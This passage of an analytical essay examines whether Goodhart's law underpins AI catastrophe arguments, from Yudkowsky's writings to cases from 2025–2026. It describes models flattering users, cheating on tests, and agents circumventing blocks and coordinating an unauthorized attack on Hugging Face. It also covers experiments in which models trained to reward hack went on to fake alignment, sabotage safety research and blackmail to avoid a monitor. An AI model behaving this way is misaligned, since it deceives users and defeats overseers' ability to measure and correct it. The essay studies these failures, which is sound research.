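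A footnote in the paper classifies this as adversarial Goodhart, with performance in training as the proxy and behaviour after training as the true goal. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, the classification is accurate but doesn't make the event more likely. For this to happen, the robot must care about what happens after training changes it, know roughly what the training rewards, and expect the threat of correction to end. Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as speculative and leave open how often these conditions will hold.

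They also mention that a trained network that is not an optimizer might not push an imperfect objective far enough to do harm, which would weaken the original argument. Training would still search hard for networks with high scores, but the network itself would not be searching the world for extreme outcomes.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* tries to bring the inner half of the problem, whether a trained model satisfies the objective its developers set, back under Goodhart's law. It criticizes the assumption that the model does, which it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. A network can represent only some behaviours, it learns from limited data, and training rarely finds the best possible settings. These errors guarantee some gap between the objective and what the model does, even if the objective is perfect. The paper argues that because nobody can describe this gap mathematically, nobody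 can rule out that it becomes harmful under strong optimization, so there should be a limit on optimizing general-purpose AI. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it provides no evidence that the gap does become harmful.

### What MIRI kept

Yudkowsky's own case changed too. On 1 April 2022, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Later that year, he listed his reasons for pessimism in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Goodhart's name does not appear in the first 36 items, which cover the technical difficulties.

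The idea behind Goodhart's law still appears in a few of the arguments about trained models. Yudkowsky argues that a reward signal never reliably measures whether an AI did what people wanted, because the AI can also get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. He concludes that a powerful enough AI would kill its operators even if it pursued exactly that signal. Similarly, he says no known function of a webcam's picture is high only in worlds that are safe for the people outside the picture. He also warns against training an AI to satisfy a detector of bad thoughts, because this partly selects for bad thoughts that the detector misses.

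In his item about human raters, Yudkowsky says that they make systematic errors, whereas Goodhart's curse assumed estimates that were right on average. If raters reliably overrate confident answers, collecting more ratings reduces random noise but leaves this bias in place, and a better learner only predicts the bias more exactly. Yudkowsky also claims that perfectly learning and maximizing the raters' rewards "kills them". *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* opens with a reader who had gone through the list carefully but felt unable to understand this point. The confusion is fair, because a bias towards confident answers doesn't kill anyone by itself. The claim also requires that the AI can take control of the rating process and would do so, which is an assumption about its power and goals.

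Yudkowsky's argument depends more on other items. He writes that training an AI on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective in new conditions, and that this alone defeats whole categories of proposals. His evidence is that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. He argues that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its goals, because experience corrects false beliefs but not goals that merely happened to fit the training cases. He also says that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed on the first critical try.

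He also asks for much less precision than he once seemed to. *Value is Fragile* argued that a nearly correct specification could still lose almost everything of value. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept an AI that performed some vital task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He still thinks a first attempt cannot produce an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection. But his main complaint is now that developers cannot reliably put any chosen goal into a trained system, so his argument depends less on the claim that a tiny error is fatal.

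In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, put the case to the general public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public may be ready to act if somebody states the danger without hedging. The book's main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. The chapter title "You Don't Get What You Train For" states the point about evolution plainly. In his review, Adler compares the task the book describes to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions in tests and a failure may be final.

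Neither idea requires a proxy to fail when it is optimized hard. A system with more or less random goals would be just as dangerous, and the need to get things right the first time would apply to any kind of mistake. Goodhart's law still explains why a better reward would not fully solve the problem, but most of the argument in *AGI Ruin* would remain even if the law were false of reward signals.

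### Would a small error be enough?

In 2022, Katja Grace objected that the usual examples of fatal small errors each remove a whole component of human values. Her objection shows why claims about small errors need to be stated precisely. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a companion to the paper by Kovarik and colleagues, distinguishes two versions of the law. In the first, every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization, which may differ from goal to goal, while in the second a single amount is dangerous for all wrong goals.

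Suppose a goal with an error of size *e* becomes dangerous once optimization passes 1/*e* on some scale. A goal off by a tenth is then dangerous beyond 10, and one off by a thousandth is dangerous beyond 1,000. Every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimization, but at any given level, goals with small enough errors are not yet dangerous. Designers who knew how powerful their system was could aim for an error that small. So Grace can accept the weaker version and still deny that a slightly wrong goal will make the next powerful system a disaster.

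The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a different approach in a 2024 essay. He first looked for the best argument that slight errors in a utility function are fatal, and found it in extremal Goodhart. The true utility function and a slightly wrong one agree fairly well in ordinary conditions, but extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function has, on average, only as much true value as a random point in that space.

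This fills a gap in the argument from statistics. When a correlation merely disappears, the most extreme search does no worse than picking at random. Picking at random is harmful if the space contains every possible arrangement of matter, because a random arrangement has nobody in it. The argument still works only if the correlation disappears completely, and Carlsmith notes that its defenders would have to explain when and why that happens.

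He then observes that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happiness in a simulated world, and Yudkowsky has used both as examples of futures without value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians mainly want to prevent suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it. Even two people who both wanted the most pleasure could have slightly different ideas of what pleasure is. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changes them a little.

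Carlsmith does not attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky, and he thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. A defender could say that humans share brains, bodies and upbringings, and would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. A defender could also say that people's selfish wants are limited, so someone with a whole galaxy would have plenty left over for others, but then it might be possible to build an AI with limited wants too.

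One can also consistently accept the conclusion and say, as many people already believe, that no person should have unchecked power over the future either. But then the argument gives a reason to fear any unchecked optimizer, not just AI. To show that AI is much worse than a human dictator, one needs separate evidence that its values would be much further from ours. Carlsmith's comparison also suggests a way to get some evidence, which is to study how far human values diverge when individuals gain wealth and power.

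### Must an agent fool itself?

In an August 2022 essay, Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, tested Goodhart's curse using the example of his brother, who cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way. If imperfect goals always lead to ruin under strong optimization, a superintelligent version of his brother would create a future that Turner found worthless. Turner thinks that conclusion is plainly wrong. He also expects that he would not choose to improve himself in ways that led him to ruin his brother's life.

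Turner argues that the curse would not apply. A raffle winner might have to choose between a book worth 10, whose value he can estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and some widgets worth 1 each, whose values he can estimate with a standard deviation of 4. He would choose wrongly about 1.5% of the time with one widget on offer, about half the time with 55, and almost always with a thousand. Turner agrees that the same would happen to him if he rated "a trillion zillion plans" for improving himself and took the highest, but he says he wouldn't do this because he knows it is a bad way to decide.

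This is a good objection to the idea that all intelligent agents must behave like the ideal maximizer. It is weaker as evidence about superintelligence, because it rests on Turner's predictions of what he would do with abilities nobody has had. He concedes that people might find it hard to become much more intelligent while keeping their values, and he later described the essay's presentation as somewhat confused. In the dialogue that makes up most of the essay, his imagined Yudkowsky replies that humans do not search hard enough to suffer the worst forms of the curse, and that AI will become more coherent than people.

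The disagreement depends on what the agent cares about. Turner avoids the dangerous search because he wants his brother to do well, and treats his own ratings as fallible evidence of that. An AI whose goal was the rating itself would have no such reason to avoid the search. Hibbard had relied on a similar difference when he said he would never replace his wife with a recording of her voice.

Turner gives another reason to think that training may not produce an AI that perfectly maximizes its raters' rewards. He thinks reward shapes a network without becoming its goal, much as the trained tutor might contain nothing that represents test scores. He also disputes the claim in *AGI Ruin* that evolution is the only known case of optimization producing minds with goals other than the one it optimized for. The brain's reward system trains each person from birth, and people end up caring about friends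 and projects as well as the reward.

There are two replies, and both are partly right. One is that training selects for high scores regardless of the network's goals. The boat that circled the lagoon didn't need to have points as a goal, and the language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments didn't need to have a high score from the reward model as a goal. Training still produced behaviour that scored well and had little to do with what the designers intended. So Goodhart's law can apply to a system that has no goals.

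The other reply is that developers often run the search that Turner would refuse to run. Best-of-*n* sampling, for example, picks the highest-scoring answer whether or not the model would have run such a search itself.

These replies defend the law but not the whole risk argument. Best-of-*n* sampling can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as it was before. If one answer in a billion would be disastrous, taking the best of 60,000 raises the chance of disaster to at most about 1 in 17,000. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, since it can keep moving the model further from where it started. But even then, a flawed score shows only that training will favour some behaviour that people did not want. It takes a further argument to show that the trained system will pursue the score, or anything else, with all its abilities and against human resistance. Goodhart's curse could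 skip that argument because its AI maximized U from the start.

### The stages side by side

The "evidence" column lists what the texts offered as evidence at the time. The dates overlap because the philosophical and experimental work happened in parallel.

| Stage | Optimizer | Proxy | Form of failure | Evidence then offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile maximizer, 2003–2011 | One superintelligent machine | A classifier's readings of human happiness | Sudden: the machine fills the world with tiny smiling figures | Thought experiments |
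| Goodhart's curse, 2017 | A utility maximizer | A utility function that is right on average | Search favours outcomes that the function overrates | Smith and Winkler's theorem, with invented examples |
| Taxonomy, 2017–2019 | Any process or agent that selects by a measure | Any measure | Four types, from mild disappointment to deliberate exploitation | Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models and everyday cases |
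| Reward hacking, 2016–2022 | A training process | A game score or simulated reward | Useless or harmful behaviour inside a simulation | Observed cases and the nine flawed rewards of Pan and colleagues |
| Loss of control, 2019 | Many trained systems, companies and governments | Profit, complaints, reported satisfaction | Gradual: people can no longer steer or repair the system | Comparisons with existing institutions in *What failure looks like* |
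| Outer and inner alignment, 2019 | Training, and perhaps the trained network as well | The training objective, and any goal the network learns in its place | The network behaves well in training and pursues something else later | Evolution and the toy examples of Hubinger and colleagues |
| Reward models, 2022–2026 | Reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling | A reward model's score | True quality rises, peaks and falls | Measured curves, mostly with another model in place of human judges |
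| MIRI's later case, 2022–2025 | A trained superintelligence | Human ratings and other reward signals, as one difficulty among many | Sudden: abilities carry over to new conditions, goals do not, and nobody gets a second try | Evolution and the arguments in *AGI Ruin* |

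## What have the language models of 2025 and 2026 added?

Until recently, people could illustrate the risk argument only with imaginary superintelligences or with laboratory programs that raced boats or summarized Reddit posts. Since 2025, examples have also come from commercial language models, some of them in public use. Goodhart's law explains some of these cases much better than others, and a better score would have prevented only some of them.

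### A chatbot trained on its users' approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains these models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first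 account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To see how such changes could do harm together, suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point more than a plain one on user ratings and 2 points less on the main signal. Flattery then raises the total reward only if user ratings carry more than two-thirds of the weight. If their weight starts at 40% and each of two changes adds 20 percentage points, either change alone brings it to only 60%. Both together bring it to 80%, and training begins to favour flattery.

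Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Garrabrant had advised people to check a choice with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's errors. The user trial was a poor second proxy because it relied on much the same approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win. The expert testers' concerns, which proved right, were a more independent check.

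Goodhart's law explains this case well. Training strengthens whatever raises ratings, and flattery can raise them without improving the answer. This is a causal failure in Garrabrant's taxonomy. But OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. A better mix of rewards would probably have been enough to fix the problem, since the old mix had restrained the flattery and people noticed the fault within days.

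A smaller error in a reward can last much longer. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit grew without the failing test or sudden change in a training measure that usually leads engineers to a bug. Rogero (2026) reports, in a review for MIRI titled *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, that a reward model OpenAI had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on answers from the trained ones, which strengthened the habit. The loop resembles one that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, in which displaying popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still.

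### Cheating on tests

Software tests look harder to please than people are, since a program either passes them or fails. But a model can also pass them by cheating. In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported that recent leading models were reward hacking. It also varied the instructions for a task to see whether asking for honest work would help. Rogero reproduces the results:

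| Added to the instructions | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the code would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests about twenty attempts with each version. If so, the differences from the original rate are only two or three attempts. The requests did not stop the cheating, but the 95% figure is weak evidence that any of them made it worse.

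These results bear on the old dispute about whether a dangerous machine would have to misunderstand its orders. Rogero notes that models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they were told not to cheat, and then cheat anyway. During training, an OpenAI model wrote "Let's hack" after working out how to skip a test. The models in these cases had represented what people wanted, but that did not determine their behavior, much as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had said. Other cases are less clear. In a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, and Thaman thinks that models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

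Calling this Goodhart's law adds little to an account of the training. If a cheat passes the tests, the reward makes cheating more likely, which Rogero calls almost tautologically true. If training also rewards cheats that ignore the instructions, there is little reason to expect that politely asking the model not to cheat will work afterwards. Better tests help, as the studies Rogero reviews generally find, but they do not always stop the cheating. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

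Yudkowsky expected the problem to grow with ability, because a stronger optimizer can exploit smaller flaws. The evidence is mixed. The software company Cursor found more reward hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found more hacking in more capable models, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. This could explain part of the disagreement, because fewer tasks are hard for a more capable model.

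### When cheating spreads

In these cases the exploit itself harms the user, who gets flattery instead of advice or a program that only appears to work. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different kind of harm. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate its reward, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and other bad actors, and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had trained or told it to deceive. Rogero adds that rates of disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research also rose drastically.

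This changes the argument because none of the wider misbehaviour earned a reward. The smile maximizer makes tiny faces because they raise its score, and the boat circled the lagoon because the targets there gave points, but sabotaging safety research did not help Anthropic's model pass a coding test. Goodhart's law predicts the cheating but not the sabotage, which came from what the model learned by cheating. Hubinger and colleagues had treated a flawed training objective and a trained network with the wrong goals as separate problems. Here the flawed objective seems to have helped produce something like the wrong goals.

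The Anthropic researchers also found a remedy that leaves the score as it is. In **inoculation prompting**, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that Meta has made freely available. Their experiment worked like this:

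1. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into its program, and its instructions included hints about how.
2. They trained the model on these problems by reinforcement learning, in five separate runs. In a second set of runs, they added an inoculating statement to the instructions, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". In a third set, they used a version of the problems without the loopholes.
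3. They then put the trained models in situations that had nothing to do with programming. In one, a company was about to install a monitor that could detect misalignment, and the model had information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. An automated auditor also tried 101 other scenarios and scored the models on eight kinds of misbehaviour.
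4. They averaged the ten scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models that learned to cheat without the inoculating statement scored between 0.25 and 0.36, well above models that never learned to cheat. Models that learned to cheat with the statement scored about as low as those that never did. The gap between passing the tests and writing a good program was the same with or without the statement, so the gap cannot explain the difference in behaviour.

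Jose and Stastny attribute the spread to an association, already present in the model, between reward hacking and being misaligned. Training that strengthens one also strengthens the other, unless the instructions present the cheating as innocent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes instead that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and does the same in other settings. This explanation is harder to reconcile with inoculation, because the inoculated models also learned to game their evaluator.

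Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model in advance that reward hacking was innocent. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model afterwards spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but this was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it. When it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than ordinary cheating models, scoring from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs. These were the four highest scores of nine runs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (1 in 126).

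In this experiment, repairing the score before training would have been enough to prevent the wider misbehaviour, because models trained on the version without loopholes did not develop it. Fixing the problem after training seems to be harder. Rogero reports that when Anthropic followed the coding training with RLHF, the misbehaviour disappeared from casual chats but persisted in more complex tasks, so developers who tested only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

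The conditions in these experiments were artificial. The researchers hinted at the cheats, Jose and Stastny made honest success impossible, and they used another language model to judge the results. They also mention a separate replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models tested. Researchers do not yet understand well why inoculation works when it does.

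### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also affects what people can find out about a model. METR estimates a model's **time horizon**, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

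The estimate depends heavily on how one counts such attempts. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. The table shows the success rate in this invented example next to METR's estimates for Sol:

| If cheating counts as | Success rate in the example | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
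| Failure (METR's standard method) | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Neither, with the attempts left out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10, or 70% | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes overstates it if it could not. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even the lowest figure would be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

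Goodhart's law applies to this case indirectly. There is no sign that OpenAI trained Sol to have a long time horizon, but METR calculates the horizon from task scores, and training had rewarded the model for high task scores. Cursor's review of Claude Opus 4.8 points to the same problem. Cursor used an auditor model to examine 731 of Opus's attempts at a coding benchmark, and Rogero reports that in 63% of the successes Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The retrieved code might be good enough to satisfy a customer, but the benchmark fails as a measure of ability, which is close to what Goodhart saw at the Bank of England.

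METR relied on this kind of measurement to assess a possible danger, that Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that Sol could not, but it had to base that conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Better tasks and clearer instructions might make the measure usable again, since METR believes that prompts and task wording both affect how often models cheat.

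METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was fairly open, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies. OpenAI also avoids training its models against their written reasoning, because this could encourage them to conceal their intentions. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might only have learned to evade detection. The number of detected incidents is itself a proxy for how safe a model is, and it can become less reliable when a developer trains and adjusts its models until the number falls.

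### An attack to find out about a scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

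The agents could already produce the answers illegitimately, but they held back because they thought the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so an agent could have submitted its illegitimate answer and passed. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had also been given tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete honestly.

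The agents were responding to a mistaken belief about the scorer. The actual score did not require an attack on anybody, so their behaviour does not fit a simple reading of Goodhart's law, in which they did whatever maximized their score. Some agents even risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Some also recognized that the attack was out of bounds. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one that acknowledged this and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The behaviour of other agents therefore probably mattered as well as the score, and Goodhart's law does not specifically account for that.

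The incident suggests that stricter scoring may not solve the problem. The agents acted as if OpenAI had already closed the loophole, so they looked for larger ones. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped more, because the agents would have had an honest way to pass. Effective isolation would have prevented them from cooperating at all, however they were scored.

The incident also happened in an evaluation, so the tendency to study a scorer must have been there when it began, and it probably came from training. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before July. OpenAI discovered this, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, which Rogero argues reinforced the models' habit of working together to find exploits. He also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization,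 fine-tuned the model o3 to hold assumptions about what users, developers and the grader preferred, then tested what it did when those preferences conflicted. It favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as its training progressed.

This is some evidence against Turner's view that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. If o3 had only habits that had once earned reward, changing its assumptions about the grader should have made little difference to its behaviour. But a tendency to favour a grader when one is present is much weaker than a settled aim to maximize reward. Jose and Stastny also showed that beliefs inserted by training can have effects that are hard to interpret.

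METR's finding about motive also calls for some caution. Its investigators worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

### How papers of 2026 use the law

Technical papers now routinely cite Goodhart's law in a sentence or two. Großmann argues that training for alignment always optimizes imperfect proxies, citing Manheim and Garrabrant for the law, Skalse and colleagues for the proof that optimizing a proxy can reduce the true reward, and Gao and colleagues for the experiment in which it did. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) moves similarly from Strathern's slogan to reward hacking and then to the scaling laws.

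The three works are convenient to combine because they look like a definition, a theorem and a measurement of the same thing. Together they justify Großmann's more modest claim that training on a proxy comes with no general guarantee, but they do not show that any particular system will fail, or how badly. Manheim and Garrabrant did not estimate how common the failures are, Skalse and colleagues warned that a hackable proxy need not be hacked, and Gao and colleagues measured the fall against another reward model.

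Quinn and colleagues use Goodhart's law mainly as a label for the errors of a language model that judges whether another model has completed a task, such as changing a customer's booking. The judge may pass an agent that writes a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. Their judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts with a standard set of criteria and 11.5% with criteria developed from labelled examples, a difference of three attempts. They describe this rate as a direct measurement of how far the judge has drifted towards rewarding form over outcome. But nobody had trained the agents to get the judge's approval, so these were ordinary errors. The law would apply only if somebody then used the judge's verdicts to select or train agents.

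*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls reward hacking "fundamentally rooted in Goodhart's Law" but also tries to explain the law. Under its **proxy compression hypothesis**, a single score has to stand for many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, so different behaviours get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks if the grader checks only the final answer. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce, and as the model and grader adapt to each other, they may converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The hypothesis is more informative than the slogan because it suggests looking for trouble wherever a bad answer is easier to produce than a good one and gets the same score. It fits the coding cases well but does not cover sabotage that earns no score, which the survey explains with a separate account of how shortcuts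 spread.

Some arguments about AI catastrophe now use the evidence on proxies only as supporting evidence. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists overoptimization, power-seeking and reward tampering among the tendencies that researchers have measured or predicted. But its main argument is that an agent with a settled goal gains if people become less likely to override it. Clark applies this even to an agent with the correctly specified goal of human welfare, so the argument does not depend on proxies being imperfect.
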